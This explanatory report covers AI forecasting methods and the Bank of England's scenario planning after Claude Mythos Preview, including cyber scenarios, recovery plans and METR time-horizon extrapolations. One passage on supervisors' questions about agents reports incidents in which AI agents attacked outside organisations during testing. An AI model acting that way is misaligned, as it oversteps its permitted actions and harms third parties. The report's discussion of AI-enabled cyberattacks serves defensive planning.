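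The institute promises to review its odds within two weeks of certain events and to explain any change of more than five percentage points. These events include an AI agent becoming able to do tasks of more than 24 hours, and several AI companies reporting that AI writes most of their code. The institute says the latter has already happened at Anthropic and OpenAI. The odds in the first version, from March 2026, probably take this into account, so it isn't clear what further news of this kind would change them.

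Dated odds also need upkeep, because they can look current even when nobody has updated the evidence behind them. The appliedAI Institute dates its last expert review to 6 August 2026, but the odds were still the same as in March, and several of the signals were out of date by then. For example, the best score listed for solving software problems was 79%, from Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, although Anthropic had announced the far stronger Mythos Preview in April.

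### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, also describes three speeds of AI progress, but it asks a panel of AI experts and other forecasters to assign the probabilities. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI is a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, beats any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them.

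The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the panel had instead been asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The institute corrected its wording. In the corrected version, quoted by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

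The distinction matters because the same answer can express completely different beliefs. One expert might be certain that AI will progress moderately and also certain that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second has reason to prepare for the rapid scenario.

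A panel can also forecast what would happen if a scenario came true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress. The median respondent in every group predicted American economic growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official forecasts. When asked to assume rapid progress, experts predicted substantial economic effects.

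This second question is useful even to people who reject the first set of odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same method for harms caused by AI. Its forecasters considered many of the questions under specific progress scenarios, so the institute could partly isolate the extra risk from rapid progress.

Conditional questions can also narrow a disagreement. In a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the institute, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of AI progress becoming more than three times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as fitting the progress of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median specialist put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. But the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% for a world in which AI does better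 than human researchers on month-long projects. So part of the disagreement may be about whether AI will get that good, which people can watch for. With only 18 participants, the figures are very rough.

### What the odds are good for

Probabilities let us find out whose forecasts are worth listening to. A common way to score them is to subtract what happened (1 or 0) from the probability of each outcome, square the differences and add them up. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. If Continued Pace turns out to be right, the appliedAI Institute will score 0.05² + 0.5² + 0.45² = 0.455. It will score 0.555 if progress accelerates and 1.355 if there is a plateau. Someone who knew nothing and gave each projection one third would score 0.667 in every case. The institute will beat this person unless there is a plateau, but we would learn very little about its skill from a single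 result in 2029. We would need many such forecasts, preferably about events that happen sooner.

Probabilities also help to rank preparations, which is useful to anyone who has to allocate a budget. The institute lists 33 measures and considers 20 of them worth taking whatever happens. Eight are for continued or accelerated progress, which it considers 95% likely in total, and five are only for accelerated progress. Those five include emergency tax measures and plans for sudden mass unemployment.

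Suppose the hospital group could build the duplicate records system for £10 million, and that it would save £30 million if AI progress accelerated but nothing otherwise (invented figures). If the probability of acceleration is 45%, the expected saving is £13.5 million, so the group should build the system. If the probability is 20%, the expected saving is £6 million, so the group shouldn't build it. The break-even probability is 10/30, or about 33%.

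This also answers part of the complaint about false precision. Nobody can know whether the right figure is 45% or 41%, but the managers only have to decide whether it is above or below a third. Two people who say 40% and 70% can agree to build the system. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of a third, such as 25% and 40%.

False precision does more harm when people compare figures from different sources. The appliedAI Institute's 45% and the Forecasting Research Institute's 23% are not comparable, although both seem to describe fast progress around 2030. The two organisations define fast progress differently and look at different dates, and the 23% is not a probability. Their average, 34%, would be meaningless, but in the example above it would lead the hospital group to spend £10 million.

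Knowing that an event has a 20% chance also gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance, as Sarma and colleagues note. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and warn against optimising plans around a single estimate. For the hospital group, this would mean asking how much damage it would avoid by patching faster, which matters more for most of its decisions than the exact odds of an attack.

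### Why a detailed story seems too likely

A scenario with many steps is less likely than any one of those steps. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it drops to 12%. A reader who finds every step convincing may still have good reason to think the whole scenario probably won't happen.

In most scenarios the steps aren't independent, which can make the whole scenario more likely. For example, if an AI company automates its research, its next model is more likely to be much stronger. The scenario's probability is found by multiplying the chances of each step given the steps before it. If the first of ten steps has a 90% chance and each of the other nine has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of about 68%. It can never be more likely than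 its least likely step, however well the steps fit together.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one part of it alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, so the combination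 seemed more than three times as likely.

Working through scenarios can also lead experts to overestimate how likely they are. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists consider possible futures for Canada and Japan, including one in which Quebec secedes. As they broke the possibilities down into more detailed stories, they rated those possibilities as more likely, and their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were generally the better forecasters, but they showed the strongest effect, apparently because they could take so many different stories seriously.

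These findings are usually used to argue against detailed scenarios, but they also give some reason to include probabilities. Officials who spend a day working through Take-Off will probably think it more likely afterwards, whether or not the report gives a number. If they have to write down probabilities that add up to 100% across a complete set of outcomes, they will at least notice when they have raised all of them at once. This doesn't work for the UK scenarios, which overlap, but a department could do it for simpler questions, such as whether criminals will have a model that is good at finding software flaws by the end of 2027.

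The low probability of one scenario is also a poor reason to dismiss the danger it describes. In the first section's scenario, someone releases an open-weight model in March and criminals use it against hospitals within weeks. That exact sequence is very improbable, but criminals could also steal a model, pay for access to one, or get it in June. The hospital group should care about the combined chance of all these paths, which may be high even if each path is unlikely. Similarly, the exact sequence of events in *AI 2027* will almost certainly not happen, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will start to speed up AI research.

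### Testing a policy inside a story

The best argument for a detailed path is that writing one can expose weak policies, even if the path itself is unlikely. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many AI policies sound good only until somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they work. In this exercise, which the group calls scenario scrutiny, the writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

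One of their examples is retraining. In a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say where the office workers go. If they take up manual jobs, the writer also has to say how many such jobs there are and how long it takes AI researchers to automate those as well. In a policy paper, the writer can skip these questions and recommend retraining because governments have often helped workers move into new jobs after a wave of automation.

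The authors also caught a mistake of their own this way. They were writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would need technology to check that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop it. They report that this changed their real-world policy priorities. This is only one self-reported case, but it is a clear example of a written story improving a plan.

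It also shows why the order of events matters. "Agree to a pause" and "develop verification technology" both look fine on a list, and the problem appears only when one has to come before the other. The UK scenarios mostly describe an end state, so they probably wouldn't reveal this problem. The hospital group's first plan had a similar flaw, because faster patching was the right measure but would have come too late.

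The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenario scrutiny has weaknesses. Readers can't tell from a story which details the writer is sure of. Writing one can also make the writer overconfident, since people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily imagine them. The project thinks the biggest risk is that planners will fix on one story, so it recommends policies that would also work in many others.

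The choice of story can also decide the result in advance. The authors argue that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival with a system it may not control. That is true in their story, but if the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, the courts still function and liability could make companies more careful. The authors accept this, and hope the disagreement will at least lead people to discuss which story is more plausible. They also say that a policy that works in one plausible story has passed only a minimum test.

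Planners can get much of this benefit without predicting a year. The hospital group could write "day 1" for the first high test score, "day 30" for the first attack on a hospital and "day 60" for the failure of a supplier, and leave open whether day 1 falls in 2027 or 2029. The group would still find out whether its measures come in time and in the right order, without arguing about when AI will reach a particular level. But it needs a calendar date for anything it has to start before day 1, such as a three-year contract for a new records system.

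## How are scenarios written after a visible event?

A visible event gives planners a date for day 1, which the hospital group left open in its day-by-day plan. Those planning for AI that finds software flaws could use 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. These planners rarely start from nothing, so it can be hard to tell which parts of a plan were written in response to the event and which already existed.

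At the Bank of England, we can separate the work that came before Anthropic's announcement from the work that came after it fairly well. The Bank, which is the UK's central bank, supervises banks and insurers, and its Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It was working on several AI dangers before April, and one of its deputy governors described that work in writing six days before the announcement. The Bank published new scenarios in July.

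### What the Bank was planning before April

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who oversee the Bank of England and the finance ministry, asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, for AI-specific stress tests. The committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks caused by AI, and thought the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, disagreed in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter dated 1 April. The letter predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, so the announcement can't have prompted any of the work she listed.

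The Bank had already published an analysis of what would happen if AI companies' share prices fell sharply. These companies were borrowing more and more to build data centres, so a fall would increasingly hurt lenders as well as shareholders. By April, Bank staff were also running scenarios of how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and the main financial markets. Breeden wrote that this would help the Bank's ordinary stress tests cover a wide range of AI outcomes.

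Another danger was that AI agents trading in financial markets might act alike, which economists call herding. If many investment firms use similar agents, the agents may all sell on bad news. This pushes prices down and gives them a reason to sell more. The Bank and its international counterparts were working on simulations to find out when agents would herd. Breeden suggested this work could also explore whether the agents' goals could take the public interest into account.

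Cyberattacks were also a familiar subject. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group brings UK financial firms and authorities together to prepare for disruption. Its AI taskforce had published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. The Bank was also working to include AI in its own cyber and operational tests.

There is less public evidence on job losses. On 5 March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) described the Bank's plans to war-game a full-blown AI shock, amid fears that AI would destroy vast numbers of jobs and many businesses. According to one unnamed person, the Bank would consider adding the results to its stress tests, because people who lose their jobs and companies that lose their customers may stop repaying loans. The exercise was probably part of the scenario analysis that Breeden described four weeks later, although she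 didn't mention job losses.

Some of these dangers have nearly opposite causes. AI share prices would fall if the technology disappointed investors, whereas mass job losses would require it to work very well. A bank could lose money either way, so a single "AI shock" scenario wouldn't cover both.

In early 2026, news of rapid AI progress contributed to a sell-off in software shares, because investors worried that AI would disrupt the companies' business. Breeden reported that the Financial Policy Committee had concluded from the sell-off that progress in AI could reduce the value of companies outside the AI industry and hurt the funds that lend to them. Private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, had growing exposure to software. The sell-off therefore showed that better AI could lead to bad loans without mass unemployment or a crash in AI shares. The committee added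 this risk to those it was monitoring, but the Bank does not seem to have written a separate scenario about it.

Parliament published Breeden's letter on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic's announcement. That day, the news outlet CNA reported the Bank's scenario work alongside the launch of Mythos Preview and quoted Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, as saying that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". A reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had prompted the Bank's scenario work. Dating work by when it began avoids this mistake, but outsiders often know only when an organisation announced it.

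### From one model to three cyber scenarios

The Bank had identified the right danger but misjudged its timing. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 29 June, Breeden (2026) said, "We were surprised this Spring", citing major advances in models that identify cyber vulnerabilities. She told her audience to prepare for further surprises.

The authorities' first joint response was advice. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a statement on 15 May, 38 days after Anthropic's announcement. In the version published by the FCA, they warned that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the danger, and firms to fix flaws faster, check their suppliers' software, restrict access to their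 systems and prepare to recover from an attack.

Security agencies had been asking for most of these measures for years, and the authorities presented them as part of the existing rules. They were a sensible place to start, because a bank should repair serious flaws quickly whichever scenario it is in.

The scenarios followed in the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank finished the text on 26 June, 80 days after the announcement. The Financial Policy Committee identified three factors that would decide whether attackers or defenders gained more from AI: how much further the technology improved, how quickly attackers got access to it, and how quickly firms got better at finding and fixing flaws. In the terms of the first section, a sudden change in the first factor would be a capability jump, and a sudden change in the second would be a deployment shock. The third factor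 is mostly about response time.

The committee combined the factors into three scenarios:

| Scenario | AI's hacking ability | Attackers' access | Defences | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No rapid gains | Spreads slowly | Firms adapt quickly enough | Constant patching, which sometimes causes outages |
| Alternative | Improves, but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on its own | Not specified | Large firms adapt, many smaller ones lag behind | Trouble at a shared supplier hits many firms at once |
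| Worst case | Improves rapidly | Comes quickly, through leaks or open-weight models | Firms adapt too slowly | Attackers exploit the same flaws at many firms, disrupting payments and trading |

The scenarios depend heavily on the backlog of known but unfixed flaws. Suppose a bank learns of 30 flaws a month in its software and can fix 40 (invented figures). If the number of new flaws rises fivefold to 150, the backlog grows by 110 a month and reaches 660 after half a year. A fivefold rise is plausible. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally published fewer than five flaws a month in its products, but in May it published 26, most of them found by AI. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

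The bank could avoid a backlog by fixing 150 flaws a month, but fixes can go wrong. If one fix in a hundred causes an outage, outages will go from about one every three months to about one every three weeks. This is why the Bank of England expects more errors and disruption in all three scenarios, including the best case. It told firms to plan for permanently faster patching, and Bailey repeated the warning to the chair of the Treasury Committee in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*.

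A conventional cyber scenario starts when an attacker gets in. The Bank's most useful addition after Mythos Preview was a best case in which attackers never gain the upper hand, but banks still suffer outages because they have to change their software so often.

Three factors with two values each would give eight combinations, far fewer than the 32 that the Government Office for Science had to narrow down. The Bank described only three, ranging from all factors favourable to all unfavourable. These are easy for a bank's board to follow, but they leave out some mixed combinations. For example, the best models might stop improving while criminals gain access to something as good as Mythos Preview, which a firm watching only for a stronger model could miss. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Counted from 7 April, that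 would put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early December 2026.

The Bank of England didn't claim the event had shown that AI could reliably break into a well-defended bank. The UK's AI Security Institute had watched recent models complete simulated attacks on company networks, but nobody was defending those networks. The Bank still warned firms against assuming that future models couldn't break into a well-defended bank. It gave no odds for the three scenarios, so it left open how much a bank should spend on the worst case.

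### What the event left alone

The July report also contained a scenario about AI share prices, which continued the work from before April. In it, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the dollar weakens, and the extra interest companies pay over governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank attributes 1.1 points of this to more expensive credit for companies and about 0.8 points to the fall in share prices.

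Bank staff then compared the damage with the downturns in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress tests. Those tests had been at least as harsh, and UK banks had withstood them, so the new scenario gave no reason for a separate test. Comparing a scenario with existing tests takes little effort and is underrated. An organisation that already holds enough capital or spare capacity for some other disaster may not need to prepare separately for AI.

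The result is less reassuring than it looks, because government bond markets keep working throughout the scenario. Elsewhere in the report, the Bank of England explains that hedge funds borrow heavily to trade both shares and government bonds, so losses on shares might force them to sell bonds quickly, disrupting the market. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if bond markets had come under pressure.

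In the autumn, worries about AI companies' prospects pushed major share indices down by around 4–6% over three months, but other markets were little affected, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. This is weak evidence about a real crash, because even a 6% fall is less than a seventh of the one in the Bank's scenario.

The job-loss scenario has shown the least progress. The Bank left the labour market out of its July analysis and promised to consider it in further work. Job losses are harder to model than share prices, which may explain the delay. Mythos Preview may also have taken up the Bank's time, but the Bank did not give that as a reason.

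Work on trading agents was also able to continue much as before, because Mythos Preview revealed very little about how AI trades. In July, the Bank of England reported that trading firms mostly used more autonomous AI for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks, rather than to trade on its own. It was also working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers.

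The table compares the Bank's work on each danger before and after 7 April.

| Danger | Before Mythos Preview | Published or announced by the end of November | Apparent effect of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agents act alike | Simulations under way | Continued research | Little or none |
| AI share prices fall | Analysis published, more scenarios under way | A scenario with figures | Little or none |
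| Job losses and loan defaults | Exercise reportedly planned | Left to later work in July | Unclear |
| Faster cyberattacks | Two industry scenarios, AI tests in preparation | Joint advice, three scenarios, AI in the 2027 test | More urgent and more severe |

### From scenarios to recovery plans

Over the summer, supervisors began to act on the harsher cyber scenarios. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance for the G20 group of large economies. In late August, he sent the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). He urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once or hits a supplier they share, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

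A recovery plan designed for an attack on one bank may not work when many are attacked at once. A bank attacked alone can call its software supplier for help, and its customers can use other banks in the meantime. If forty banks call the same supplier on the same morning, most will have to wait. They may also be unable to trust their backups, if those are connected to the systems the attackers entered.

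Bailey's letter therefore stressed that banks should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports. This means rebuilding them on empty machines from clean copies of software and data. The Bank had raised the idea in July, along with a stand-in facility that would provide only a minimum level of service.

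By October, supervisors were pressing banks about this. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, describes how their methods differed. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to examine bare-metal recovery, but intended to work with the industry rather than impose new requirements. The European Central Bank had written to banks in July and given them until the end of October to plan for AI-enabled attacks, including through better backups and recovery. American regulators asked banks how they used AI agents, what limits they set, and how they would shut the agents down.

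A deadline is more likely to produce a plan on time, but bare-metal recovery is expensive, and a bank may respond with a plan it can't carry out. The British approach gives banks more time to find out what works, but it could also let a reluctant bank put off the expense for years. The Reuters report mentions significant gaps at some firms but doesn't compare the results of the two approaches.

European banks and regulators complained that they had limited access to Mythos Preview. The restrictions kept the model away from criminals, but also left many banks and regulators planning for a model they couldn't examine, which made it harder for some of them to judge the danger.

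The American questions about agents followed incidents over the summer in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during testing. As with Mythos Preview, the incidents made supervisors' existing concern more urgent. Breeden had already warned in June that financial rules weren't designed for autonomous agents and that people couldn't realistically approve everything the agents did, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

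Banks were already using agents widely by then. In a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mainly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part. The FCA also confirmed that firms would have to report significant AI failures and near misses, which should give later scenario writers more real cases to use.

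On 26 November, in its next *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank singled out agents and open-weight models as areas where AI had advanced since July. Both matter for the July scenarios, and open-weight models are one way attackers gain access in the worst case. The Bank also announced that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The authorities would separately rehearse how to coordinate during several cyber incidents at once.

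The Treasury Committee got part of what it asked for in January. It wanted AI-specific tests for market shocks, but the test that now has a date covers cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes AI market turmoil as one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, which would examine how banks, insurers and funds affect each other. The current exercise already includes a fall in AI share prices, but as part of a wider global recession, and it won't conclude until 2027.

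Mythos Preview had a clearer effect on how severe the scenarios are than on which test came first. Supervisors now ask banks to prepare for many firms failing at once, and for a faster attack than before. Mythos Preview may also have pushed the cyber test ahead of the market test, but the Bank was already working to include AI in cyber tests before April, and its system-wide exercise was focused on private markets.

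An executive at a large European bank told Reuters in October that major damage could come within six months. This is a single anonymous opinion, but if it is right, banks will need working recovery plans before the Bank tests them in 2027.

### The steps in common

The Bank never published a procedure for responding to AI events, but its responses to the software sell-off, Mythos Preview and the agent incidents have enough in common to reconstruct one. A hospital group could have followed the same steps in April:

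1. **Write down what the event showed and what it didn't.** Mythos Preview showed that AI could find and exploit serious flaws on its own. It didn't show that criminals had such a model.
2. **Trace how the danger could reach the organisation.** The software sell-off led the Bank from falling shares to the funds that had lent to software companies. For the hospitals, the route might run through a records supplier that they share with fifty others.
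3. **Check which existing plans already cover it.** A plan for a long power cut may also help when the records system fails, as long as staff can work on paper.
4. **Start the measures that help in every version.** The authorities gave their advice on patching six weeks before the Bank finished its scenarios.
5. **Write a few scenarios around what is still unknown, and use them to test the expensive measures.** The hospitals need these to decide on a duplicate records system, but not to decide on faster patching.

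The Bank didn't always complete every step. After the software sell-off, it stopped after monitoring and asking lenders to check their exposure, which seems reasonable for a fairly small event.

The order matters most for the fourth step. The hospital group needs 80 days to speed up its patching. If it had waited for the Bank to finish its scenarios on 26 June, it would have been ready on 14 September. With the trigger from the first section, it would have taken 15 days to notice the announcement and 5 to decide, and been ready on 16 July. By the Bank's figures for open-weight models, criminals might have had an equivalent of Mythos Preview from early August.

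## How much warning do trend signals give of a capability jump?

The hospital group in the previous section began preparing only after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. It could have begun earlier by tracking how fast AI models were improving and estimating when one would become dangerous. Planners usually care about when AI will reach a particular level of ability, such as working through a long attack on its own, and they can estimate that date by assuming steady progress. They can't predict a capability jump this way, because a jump is by definition a departure from the trend, but a jump would bring the date forward. So unless progress slows, the group should have its defences ready by the estimated date at the latest.

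### Counting the doublings

METR's time horizon suits this kind of estimate because it has grown by doubling. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the doubling continues at a steady rate, the time left before a threshold is the number of doublings still to come multiplied by the length of each:

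*warning time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value)*

The logarithm counts the doublings left before the threshold. For example, a model with a 2-hour time horizon is three doublings away from a 16-hour threshold, because 16 = 2 × 2³. If each doubling takes four months, the warning time is twelve months. Raising the threshold to 32 hours adds four months, whereas halving the doubling time removes six. When more than two doublings remain, a twofold error in the doubling time therefore changes the warning time more than a twofold error in the threshold.

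### A backtest on Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview offers a way to test the formula. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the measure, added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, at "at least 16 hours". Sixteen hours is three times 320 minutes, or about 1.58 doublings. The predicted wait depends on how far back the trend goes:

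| Trend since | Doubling time | Predicted time from Opus 4.5 to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 141 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 207 days |
| 2019 | 196 days | 311 days |

A slightly slower version of the seven-month trend, with a doubling time of 207 days, gives 328 days.

METR listed a 16-hour model 165 days after the release of Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 gives a date 24 days too early, and extrapolating the trend since 2023 gives one 42 days too late. A planner who trusted the seven-month trend would have expected a 16-hour model in October 2026, about five months too late.

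This test relies on hindsight, so it overstates how well a planner could have predicted from the most recent trend. METR didn't publish the 89-day figure until 29 January, and calculated it partly from Opus 4.5's own result. At Christmas, a planner had only the results from METR's older tasks. These put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and give a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so the formula predicts 189 days, or 1 June. That is still a fairly good prediction, though not as good as the one made with hindsight.

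The starting value is very uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 89 days, the warning time is 222 days at the low end of that interval and 35 days at the high end. The hospital group needs 100 days, so it would have had enough time at the low end but not at the high end.

Between the two measurements, on 3 March, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' figures by up to about 20%. If the correction lowered the figure for Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the prediction rises from 141 to 170 days.

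The end date is also debatable. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 134 days after releasing Opus 4.5 and a week earlier than the fastest trend predicted.

The largest gap in the evidence is that METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", is only a lower bound. If the true time horizon was 32 hours, time horizons had doubled every 64 days since Opus 4.5, much faster than any of the three trends. Mythos Preview may therefore have been a capability jump on this measure that METR couldn't detect. The backtest is evidence against relying on the seven-month trend, but it doesn't show whether the right doubling time is two, three or four months.

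A later model allows a second, rougher check of the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that METR's November update found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week is 40 hours, that is 2.9 doublings from Opus 4.5, which would take 259 days at the trend since 2024. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, 283 days after Opus 4.5's release. The work-week figure is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks again, but a three-week error over nine months is small.

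### When could AI do a month of work?

In the two UK scenarios where AI progress continues at about its recent pace, AI can do month-long tasks by 2030. The formula gives a rough estimate of how soon that could happen, at least for software.

The Government Office for Science puts the time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the time horizon reaches a month of work around May 2027, only eleven months after the office published its scenarios. If each takes seven months, it reaches that length in spring 2028.

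The June 2026 report still cites the seven-month doubling time, but it also gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months. Each doubling therefore took about three months, which is hard to reconcile with the seven-month figure. At that pace, the time horizon would reach month-long tasks in early 2027.

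Even with pessimistic inputs, the date falls before 2030. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the 12-hour figure, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, with a doubling every seven months, AI would reach 167 hours around the start of 2029. A department that plans to have its policy ready by 2030, the date on the cover, could be one to three years late for this feature of the scenario.

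The office warns against extrapolating from a single measure, and the time horizon has several weaknesses that matter more as the threshold gets further away. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. METR compares AI with people who have little context for the task, such as new hires or freelancers. Employees who already know the software would often be much faster, so a "month-long" task on METR's scale may take them well under a month.

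Long tasks are also the hardest to measure. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

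An error of this kind largely cancels out in the backtest because it affects both Opus 4.5 and the 16-hour threshold, but it doesn't when the threshold is a month of someone's actual work. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the May 2027 date almost five months earlier or later.

The doublings may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed much of the easy stretch during 2024, which may have made the trend since then look faster than it will be for long tasks. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Faisal reports that METR's November update gives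 a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The required success rate makes a bigger difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of four hours at 80% success, at most a quarter of its time horizon at 50%. A month-long task is 5.4 doublings from four hours, so if each doubling takes four months, the date moves to around the beginning of 2028. A planner who needs AI to succeed 80% of the time would therefore expect to wait at least eight months longer than one who is worried about AI succeeding half the time.

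### Test results and real work

Naam mainly argues that these dates have little to do with real work. He uses data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. In this data, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for the ambiguous or impossible tasks researchers sometimes give AI. Naam calculates that benchmark estimates are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure.

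A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If each doubling takes four months and real work improves as fast as test results, real work would reach any given level 20 months after test results do. Naam thinks the delay is growing, because the time horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to AI as the models improved, which could make the rise look larger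 or smaller than it was.

The success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Other tests outside METR's usual range show similar weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on work that its own staff do, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

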